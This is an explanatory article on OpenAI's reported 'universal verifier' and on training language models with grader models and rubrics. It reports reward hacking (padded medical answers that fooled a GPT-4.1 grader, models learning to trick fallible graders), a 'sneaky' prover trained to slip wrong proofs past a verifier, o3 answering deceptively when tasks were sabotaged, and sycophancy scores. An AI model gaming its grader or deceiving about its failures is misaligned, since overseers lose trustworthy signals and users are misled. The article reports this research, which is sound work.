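# OpenAI's reported "universal verifier" and reinforcement learning on tasks without checkable answers

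## Rewards from checkable answers, and what OpenAI had published about grader models before August 2025

A "universal verifier" is a language model that grades other models' answers in many subjects, so that developers can train on its grades where no answer key exists. The name comes from an August 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had built such models. Developers use them in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training works well where a computer can check answers by rule. A grader model would extend it to work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as a long proof in prose, a research report or a story. Researchers also call a grader model a "verifier" or a "judge".

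### Sample, grade, update

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Reinforcement learning depends on that variety. The training software samples several answers to a question, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. It then moves on to the next question. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, summarizes the cycle as sample, grade, update.

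"Better" needs a point of comparison, and a common choice is the other answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, uses an algorithm of this type, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, each answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

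If a model gives four answers to 17 + 26 (43, 42, 33 and 43), an answer key scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (This uses the population standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the formula gives about ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention among the things the estimate depends on.) The update then raises the probability of the two answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the other two. DeepSeek's version also limits how far one batch can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

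If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why OpenAI warns customers that a model with a 0% success rate cannot bootstrap itself to better performance. A grader that adds the same bonus to every answer does no harm, because the mean rises by the same amount and only differences within the group count. But if the grader accepts one of the wrong sums, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 1 and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58, so training reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as the right ones.

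### Why mathematics and code came first

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. Each of these answers, about 5.3 million in total, needed a score. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Scoring on that scale has to take little computation. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the key. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a suite of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Its check is a simple function that returns a fixed positive reward if the answer passes and zero if it fails. A wrong answer fails such a check however confident the working sounds.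 But a check of only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, so OpenAI tells customers to design tasks that are hard to guess.

A legal memo on whether a non-compete clause would hold up in court has no reference answer that a program could match. Two good memos may reach opposite conclusions, and a bad one may reach the right conclusion by luck. A bad memo can also score well on anything a simple program could count, such as length or the number of cases cited. A story is harder still to check, because nobody can say what conclusion it should reach. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a reference book on the subject, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable". OpenAI advises its customers to test whether conscientious experts, working independently with the same information, arrive at the same answer. If they do not, it suggests revising or reframing the task.

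Developers had a way to score such work before RLVR. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The model outputs a single number, which serves as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists subjectivity and the cost of collecting data as the drawbacks that RLVR removes. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. It did use them for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on preference rewards could also lead to reward hacking. The preferences behind its helpfulness score came from another DeepSeek model, which judged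 each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts.

The kind of grader model discussed here reads written instructions, often with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria for the task), and can reason in writing before it gives a score. A developer can change the standard by editing the instructions, without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

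### Why the grader need not be cleverer

This looks circular. If the grader has no more legal knowledge than the model it grades, it is unclear what the model could learn from it.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and itself takes some searching, but confirming that 83 is one takes a single division. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea that discrimination is easier than generation as a central hypothesis behind many proposals for supervising strong AI systems. The idea clearly holds for factoring but much less clearly for fiction, where noticing that an ending is weak may take much the same taste as writing a good one.

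The grader can also be given advantages over the model it grades. It can spend longer on an answer than the model spent writing it. It can be given a reference answer that the model never sees, run code, or open the pages that a report cites. A developer can average several gradings to reduce noise.

In software engineering, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based grader to choose which of an agent's attempts to train on. It reports that the gains did not require an expert-level grader, only one that was strong at checking. The experiment used the grader to filter training data and left reinforcement learning to future work, so it does not test what happens when a model adapts to the grader's weak spots over thousands of training steps.

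### Grader models at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI was using models to grade other models' outputs more than two years before the August 2025 reports. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models", in which a copy of GPT-4 classified another GPT-4 model's output using a human-written rubric similar to a multiple-choice form. The classification provided an extra reward during reinforcement learning, alongside the reward from a model of human preferences. Its narrow purpose was to make GPT-4 refuse harmful requests and stop it refusing harmless ones.

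The prover-verifier games of July 2024 aimed instead to make a strong model's solutions easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used grade-school mathematics problems and two models from the GPT-4 family, a "prover" that wrote solutions and a "verifier" trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover against it in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round so that it would learn to reject similar ones.

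OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that when researchers trained the prover for correct answers alone, its solutions became hard to follow, and human contractors with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. After the game, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as before any of this training, but the prover kept only about half of the gain in accuracy.

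The size of the verifier also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. The result is a reason for caution about using a model as its own grader. The method still needed known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, and the experiments used a single dataset.

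The closest precedent for the reported universal verifier is the training described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025). Deep research is an agent that browses the web in many steps and writes a report. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks that ranged from questions with known answers to "more open-ended tasks with accompanying rubrics for grading". During training, a chain-of-thought model, which reasons in writing before it answers, graded the responses against the known answers or the rubrics. A commercial OpenAI product had therefore already learned partly from a model's judgement of open-ended work. The two-sentence passage gives no figures for the grader's accuracy or the share of tasks that had rubrics.

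### The graders OpenAI sold

OpenAI also let customers train its o4-mini reasoning model against graders of their own design, a service called reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's technical documentation, *Graders*, describes several types, from exact string matching to custom Python code. One type, the "score model" grader, uses a second OpenAI model to score answers. The customer writes a prompt template, and for each answer the system fills in the reference answer and the output of the model being trained. The second model takes the completed prompt and returns a list of reasoning steps and a number, typically between 0 and 1. In the documentation's sample prompt, an exact match scores 1, a somewhat similar meaning 0.5, and anything else 0. Customers could also combine graders by formula, for instance giving half the reward for a correct yes-or-no field and half for a model's score for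 the accompanying explanation.

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, published on 23 May 2025, works through an example in which a model had to read a description of a patient and name the most likely outcome or phenomenon in exactly one phrase. The example used 100 training questions and 100 test questions, each with a reference answer, and went through three graders.

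The first grader compared strings, combining a measure of word overlap with a bonus for an exact match. This type of grader marks down "gouty arthritis" when the answer key has "gout". The reward stayed flat because the signal was too poor for o4-mini to learn from.

The second was a model, GPT-4.1, with a points system: 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the right disease family, 0.15 for an exact match, 0.15 for partial overlap of terms, and a deduction of 0.10 for an unrelated answer. Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the gain was false because the model being trained had begun to pad its one-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the correct answer was aspirin, it might answer with chewable aspirin at a stated dose plus nitroglycerin. Padding worked because extra terms gave an answer more chances to match something, and the rules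 didn't penalize length.

For the third grader OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 and rewrote the prompt, using the padded answers as material. It now sorted each answer into one of six levels, from the same concept (1.00) down to unrelated (0), and gave 90% of the weight to clinical meaning and 10% to spelling. Crohn disease, where the key says ulcerative colitis, scores 0.308. OpenAI tested the tuned model three times on the 100 test questions, alongside the original o4-mini and the larger o3:

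| Model | Score in each of three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini before training | 0.675, 0.676, 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721, 0.713, 0.724 | 0.719 |
| o3, no extra training | 0.649, 0.672, 0.714 | 0.678 |

The gain of about five points deserves some caution, because the model was trained against the same grader that produced these scores, and o3's three runs differ by more than six points with no training. The tuned model barely improved on the old string-based score, which OpenAI says it expected, and some wordiness returned. OpenAI used o3 to spot-check the grader's judgements, with no check by a doctor, and told readers that expert review was essential for real use. o3 and the tuned model sometimes scored zero on the same questions, which led OpenAI to suspect errors in the answer key.

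OpenAI is now withdrawing these tools. According to its current schedule, it closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, will shut down the graders in its evaluation product on 30 November 2026, and will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. An earlier version of the schedule, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning. Withdrawing a customer product is not evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models.

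The medical grader's prompt lists clinically critical adjectives and includes an instruction to map terms to medical coding systems, so a customer training a model on contracts would have had to write a new one. The deep research grader covered a wider range of work, open-ended reports, but it used rubrics supplied with the tasks. OpenAI was therefore already using models' grades as rewards by August 2025, and The Information's reports added the claim that such grading had become general.

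## What was reported in summer 2025, and what OpenAI has said itself

About two weeks before The Information reported on a "universal verifier", OpenAI researchers publicly discussed new methods for hard-to-verify tasks while explaining a result in mathematics.

### The Olympiad result

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces much of Wei's thread. The model solved five of the six problems under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

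OpenAI hired three former medalists to grade each proof independently and finalized a score only once all three agreed. These were not the competition's own marks. The graders judged the finished proofs, so their grading doesn't show how OpenAI scored the model's attempts during training.

Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in test-time compute, the computing power a model uses on a question before it answers. He also wrote that progress on such proofs requires going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that the team had developed new techniques that made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. Wei distinguished the Olympiad model, a research experiment, from GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. He wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

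Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, the three core members of the team, gave more detail soon afterwards in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the final push took a couple of months. Some colleagues doubted the technique at first. Wei said the early evidence that won people over was progress on hard-to-verify tasks; earlier reinforcement learning had concentrated on verifiable rewards. Brown said the team's techniques for longer thinking, hard-to-verify tasks and parallel computation were all general, and that OpenAI had either used them in other systems or planned to.

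None of the three mentioned a grader model. What they described is consistent with one, but also with other arrangements. Brown confirmed that the system had a "multi-agent" part but declined to give details. That part might have been several copies of a model criticizing one another's drafts while answering, which would improve the proofs without changing how OpenAI computed rewards in training.

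On the sixth problem, the model returned "no answer" after a great deal of computation, which is a small clue about those rewards. Brown recalled mathematicians complaining that earlier reasoning models produced convincing but wrong arguments on problems they couldn't solve. A careless grader would reward such arguments, so whatever scored this model's attempts probably penalized at least some of them.

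### Whether a proof is hard to verify

Sceptics outside OpenAI objected that proofs are a poor example of a hard-to-verify task, since software can in principle check every step of a proof once it is translated into a formal language such as Lean. Training on proofs might therefore teach a model something like an internal proof checker, and a technique that works because mathematical correctness is so definite could fail on a legal memo. Calling the technique "general-purpose" doesn't rule this out, since OpenAI could have applied a general method to a very large number of proofs. Google DeepMind had also shown with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry that specialized systems can solve many Olympiad problems.

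Brown explained the label in his thread. Olympiad proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, whereas every answer on the AIME, the American competition that DeepSeek used to track its model, is a whole number from 0 to 999. DeepSeek scored 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero. Grading that many proofs, at one hour of expert time each, would take one person more than 2,500 working years.

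In the Sequoia interview, Wei explained why the team worked in ordinary language rather than Lean. He thinks people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalize, and informal proofs posed difficulties similar to those of the broader tasks the team was interested in.

The two sides mean different things by "hard to verify". An Olympiad proof takes experts a long time to check, but they agree once they have checked it, as the medalists did on every proof. A short story takes minutes to read, but good readers may never agree on how good it is. The Olympiad result is strong evidence that OpenAI could train a model for work like the proofs, but weak evidence that it could do so for work like the story. The writing in the proofs doesn't strengthen that weaker evidence, because Wei called their style "a little atrocious" and said the team had not tried hard to make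 them readable. He thought OpenAI could fix that with the methods it already used for ChatGPT.

### The Information's articles

On 1 August The Information published "Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5", by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati. Most of it is behind a paywall. The free opening cites two people involved in developing o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of early 2025. They said the gains OpenAI had announced in December 2024 largely vanished when researchers turned the underlying system into a chat model. According to the article's summary, researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help overcome a wider slowdown.

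"Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon", by Palazzolo and Rocket Drew, followed in The Information's AI newsletter on 4 August, three days before GPT-5's release. The free text is only a couple of sentences long and ends before any description of the verifier. In it, Palazzolo and Drew write that reinforcement learning had become popular partly because researchers could use AI to write large numbers of questions and answers in fields such as biology and medicine, and that it works best when researchers can verify answers quickly.

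Most people therefore know about the verifier only secondhand. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's reporting, describes a universal verifier that automatically rates the quality of a model's responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also used the verifier in the Olympiad model, and the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had suggested that this reinforcement learning system could be the basis of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In other retellings, the verifier also consults various sources to research the answers it checks.

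The Decoder's article also helps explain why such a tool would matter to OpenAI. A model code-named Orion, meant to succeed GPT-4o, had disappointed, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. Changes to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had worked on small models but not on large ones, and good web text was running short. Reinforcement learning was another way to improve the models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained o3 by having it answer expert-level questions and improve by comparing its responses with human solutions. Because this method requires a human solution for every question, a grader that didn't need one would make far more material usable for training.

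Accounts differ on the verifier's role in GPT-5. The Decoder describes OpenAI as relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, and especially on the verifier. It does not explicitly state that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the verifier, though a reader could easily assume so because the whole article is about GPT-5. Retellings that credit the model's gains mainly to the verifier claim more than The Decoder does, and they fit poorly with its description of those gains as modest. On 11 August, after the launch, The Information wrote that GPT-5 had improved in coding and creative writing, as it had predicted. A grader that can judge fiction could have improved the creative writing, but so could new training data or more human feedback.

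### "Just a language model as a judge"

Some unimpressed outside readers argued that, if the secondhand descriptions are right, OpenAI's technique amounts to having one language model grade another's work, which researchers had been doing for years. OpenAI itself had used model grades as rewards in training GPT-4 and deep research.

OpenAI could give the grader advantages over the model it grades, such as more computing time and search tools. Training would then push the model towards the conclusions a better-informed version of itself would reach. How much this can improve the model depends on how often the grader is wrong and whether the model learns to exploit its errors. OpenAI has given no figures on either for a universal verifier.

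The reporters might also have misunderstood their sources, though a crude misunderstanding is less likely because Drew had worked as a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Others suspected a more sophisticated design, such as a form of debate in which one model breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. No public evidence supports that guess over the simpler one.

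The sceptics are probably right about the type of technique, but it could still be important. Verifiable rewards are also a simple idea, and they were enough to produce R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics.

### What OpenAI published with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), claims improvements in writing, coding and health and does not mention a universal verifier. In the brief training section of the accompanying safety document, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, but does not explain how it scored their answers.

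Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes two rewards more specifically. One concerned sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI has therefore confirmed that it trained GPT-5 partly on a quality that has no checkable answer and takes judgement to assess. But it doesn't say in the card whether a model or a person assigned the scores, and a sycophancy score is much narrower than a general measure of quality.

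The other reward was for honesty about failure. OpenAI gave the GPT-5 reasoning model coding tasks that it could not complete, broke its web tools, or removed an image that a question referred to, and then rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. In a test with missing images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and the GPT-5 reasoning model did so 9% of the time. This reward resembles a verifiable one in that OpenAI had sabotaged the tasks and knew in advance what an honest answer would be.

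The card also describes a grader much like the one in the secondhand accounts. To measure how often GPT-5 made factual errors, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find mistakes in its responses. People independently assessed the claims the grader extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. For longer factual answers on public test sets, o3 listed the claims in each response. Another instance of o3 then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

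By August 2025, OpenAI therefore had a model that researched other models' answers. But OpenAI describes these graders as tools for evaluation, and a grader can be good enough to measure a finished model without being safe to train against. OpenAI acknowledges reward hacking in the same card, writing that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

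OpenAI found that the choice of grader affected scoring accuracy on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. According to a footnote in the launch post, the default grader, GPT-4o, frequently mis-scored responses, while a reasoning model such as o3-mini graded much more accurately on the samples OpenAI inspected.

On launch day, Max Schwarzer, one of the researchers OpenAI credits for GPT-5, also pointed to rewards in an interview. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025) reports that he attributed progress to discipline in designing reward functions, which OpenAI had also applied to hallucinations and safety. This is consistent with the use of a grader model, but equally consistent with better rules and cleaner data.

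### Later statements by OpenAI staff

Tworek, by then OpenAI's vice president of research, discussed verifiers and reward design in an October 2025 interview, according to the episode notes of The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). The notes also list a chapter on reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding. According to Kowalski's summary in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, Tworek's position is that reinforcement learning can work in any field where someone can evaluate the results and compute a feedback signal, even if answers are not simply right or wrong. A universal verifier would have to meet that condition, but the summary does not confirm that OpenAI has met it.

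In Kowalski's summary, Tworek also said that reinforcement learning alone does not lead to AGI, because it needs pretraining to succeed. He later left OpenAI, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him as unwilling to call a model AGI until it can work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. Both views qualify his reported remark about the verifier.

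Josh McGrath works on post-training at OpenAI, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. In the show notes to Latent Space's *State of post-training from GPT-4.1*, an interview from late 2025, he describes training on human preferences and training on verifiable rewards as mathematically the same kind of method with different input data. The main difference, in his account, is how far a developer can trust the signal. A universal verifier would have to give developers a signal they can trust in fields with no answer key.

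In an April 2026 interview, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had seen very encouraging signs that it could scale reinforcement learning in more general domains. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he links tasks that are hard to evaluate with tasks that take a long time. A mathematical problem that needs a year's work has a clear test of success at the end, but nobody can say exactly what good work looks like on the first day. He argues that a model therefore has to learn to judge partial progress, even in mathematics.

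Yann Dubois, who co-leads the team that assembles OpenAI's final post-training runs, gave the clearest confirmation that the company takes grader models seriously as a training tool. Speaking after the release of GPT-5.5, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he called the use of models as judges "vital for training" and said that a large part of his team works on it. He also said that better models make better teachers for other models, and that the same methods work for both evaluation and training.

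Dubois described o1-preview and o3 as still optimized mainly for verifiable rewards, and he placed the move to messy real-world work mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before most of that move. Brown had likewise told Sequoia that building the Olympiad techniques into OpenAI's models more broadly would take some time. An early version of the verifier could still have been used in GPT-5's training, since Brown also said that OpenAI might already have used some of the techniques elsewhere. But the two men's statements make it less likely that the verifier was the main reason for GPT-5's improvements.

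### Which claims have OpenAI's word behind them

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks and used them in the Olympiad model | Wei and Brown | Confirmed by OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5 | GPT-5 system card | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI considers judge models vital for training | Dubois, 2026 | Confirmed by OpenAI staff, without details |
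| OpenAI has a "universal verifier" that can rate even creative writing | The Information's reporting, as relayed by The Decoder | Reported, not confirmed |
| OpenAI used that verifier in the Olympiad model | The Decoder | Reported, not confirmed |
| The verifier accounts for most of GPT-5's gains | Later retellings | Inferred by outsiders |
| The verifier is a standard judge with extra computing power and tools, or a form of debate | Outside commentators | Inferred by outsiders |

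Named journalists at an outlet with sources inside OpenAI reported on the verifier. Some outsiders treat its existence as a guess, which is too dismissive of that report, particularly now that Dubois has confirmed the general approach. For example, the blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* mentions the verifier as something that "some speculated" about.

The word "universal" has the least support. Dubois described separate teams for separate fields and a deliberate choice of which fields to improve first. He said the main constraints were collecting the right data and finding people who care about a particular problem. Someone like him, with no legal training, would struggle to know what to change in a model's legal work, he said. He thought cybersecurity had advanced quickly because anyone can immediately test whether a reported vulnerability is real. Such differences between fields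 should matter less if OpenAI had one grader that worked equally well everywhere, though they might persist because even a perfect grader needs realistic tasks to grade. Still, his account sounds more like a shared method that specialists adapt to each field than a single model that can grade anything.

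## How published grader systems work, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has not disclosed the design of its verifier, but other companies and universities have published systems with the same aim. There is no public evidence that any of these is OpenAI's method, though they show what such a system needs and how well it can work.

### A checklist for every question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest designs. The researchers, at the training-data company Scale AI, wanted to train a model on medical and scientific questions that call for an explanation. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria, each clear enough for a judge to apply without outside knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both using a reference answer in place of an expert's guidance.

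One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150 because rapid correction is also risky. Under the rubric, an answer earns five points for using the formula, five for recommending about 150, four for explaining why the first dose is partial, and fewer for details. A judge model can use the rubric to check whether an answer recommends the safe dose, even if it could not have worked out that dose itself.

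Rubrics written this way also carry over mistakes from the questions. A chemistry question in the same data is about "immulcifiers", presumably emulsifiers, and its rubric gives four points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 20,000 questions in each of the two subjects. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini scored them, and the same group-based algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1 updated the model. The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In one, the judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and software added up the weights of the criteria that were met. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, though it is harder to trace to individual criteria.

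### The arithmetic of a rubric

With separate marks, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for the non-compete memo gives 5 points for identifying the legal test that applies, 3 for applying it to the clause's length and territory, and 2 for stating how certain the conclusion is. Four memos might score as follows:

| Memo | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
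|---|---|---|---|
| A | Legal test, application | 0.8 | +1.09 |
| B | Legal test, certainty | 0.7 | +0.65 |
| C | Legal test | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| D | Certainty | 0.2 | −1.53 |

The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.229, which gives the advantages in the last column. Memo C identifies the right test, the most valuable item on the list, but training still makes the memo slightly less likely because two others scored higher. A pass-or-fail check on the legal test alone would have given A, B and C the same advantage of +0.58, so the model would have learned nothing from the differences between them. The rubric doesn't specify a conclusion, so two memos that disagree about the clause can both earn full marks.

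An error in grading one response changes the advantages of the whole group. If the judge wrongly credits D with applying the test, D's reward rises to 0.5 and its advantage to −0.96. C's advantage drops from −0.22 to −0.96, although the judge graded C correctly.

### How much the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote marking criteria. They trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

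| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best method beats the unguided rating by 12 points. Nearly 8 of those points come from showing the judge a reference answer, and about 4 come from the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues treat the 32.0% as a clear win over the 31.7%, but a 0.3-point gap is weak evidence for that.

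The exact weights seem to matter little. In a separate comparison, removing the labels marking criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Making the criteria specific to the question matters more, since rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general qualities such as accuracy and concision.

In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and the final test, so some of the gain on HealthBench could come from the model learning to suit that judge. But on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the rubric-trained model also scored 7% higher in relative terms than the model trained on unguided ratings, and a judge's preferences can hardly explain that difference.

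### Vetoes, diminishing credit and staged training

A weighted sum lets a model make up for a serious failure with easy points elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe Rubicon, a system from Ant Group and Zhejiang University that gives some criteria a veto, so that failing one cancels all other points. With a veto on the legal test, memo D would score 0 instead of 0.2. Rubicon also reduces the extra credit for excelling on a single criterion past a certain level, so the model gains more by improving where it is weak.

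Rubicon trains in stages because training on one kind of task can weaken performance on another. When Huang and colleagues trained only on creative and empathetic tasks, the model scored about six points lower on each of two tests of following precise instructions. Training only on instruction-following tasks lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They therefore trained on instruction-following first and added the creative tasks afterwards.

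Huang and colleagues trained Rubicon from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, using about 5,000 examples from a pool of more than 900,000. People, models, or both wrote the more than 10,000 rubrics, and critic models applied them. Rubicon averaged 70.50 on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, up from 65.29 before training. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 20 times as large, scored 68.08. Huang and colleagues compare Rubicon with the model before training, not with one trained on an ordinary weighted sum, so the result doesn't show how much the vetoes or the diminishing credit contributed.

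One sample answer raises doubts about what the training improved. The rubric for a "plain narrative" style asks for short, simple sentences and warns against polished prose. The original model, asked when it had felt most alive, replied that it was an AI and had no such moments. The trained model's answer was less robotic, but it invented a solo trek through the Alps and included the kind of prose the rubric warns against, such as "My body was a symphony of ache".

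The training raised scores on competition mathematics slightly but lowered a programming score from 63.77 to 59.43. Huang and colleagues left open how to combine rubrics with verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites one study in which using fixed checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions outperformed using either alone.

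### Rubrics that change during training

Someone writing a rubric before training cannot anticipate what the model will discover or which bad habits it will pick up. This is a particular problem for research reports, where a good answer may depend on sources the writer never saw. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by rewriting the rubrics during training.

Their software first searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. At every training step, GPT-4.1 compares the model's latest answers and adds criteria that reward useful findings only some answers contain or penalize faults such as copying source text word for word. GPT-4.1 mini marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The software drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, since it cannot affect their advantages, and keeps the ones on which their scores differ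 most.

The DR Tulu team started from Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate about 16,000 research sessions by GPT-5, and then ran reinforcement learning on roughly 9,000 questions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four tests of long research answers from 53.9 to 65.6. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model nearly four times the size, averaged 50.0, and OpenAI's deep research averaged 64.9. DR Tulu's small lead over OpenAI's system comes from the test on scientific literature, where it scored 88.3 against 79.6. OpenAI's system scored higher on the other three.

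Rewriting the rubrics accounts for only a small part of the gain, adding up to two points over keeping the initial, search-based ones. In an experiment more relevant to the idea of a universal verifier, Shao, Asai and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from. After 1,000 steps the trained model averaged 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT graders and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. A grader no stronger than the starting model was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement at that stage. The grader had better information because it could compare several answers and use search results when writing the criteria.

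More recent work uses rubrics to guide training as well as to score answers. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test, finds which abilities the model is weak in and focuses training on them. It reports gains of up to 7.43 points over the starting model on science questions.

### A grader for proofs, and a check on the grader

The closest public parallel to OpenAI's Olympiad result is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language. The rewards came from a grader that had no reference solutions or formal proof checker.

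The researchers trained the grader first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. They then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to describe a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted score and the expert's score.

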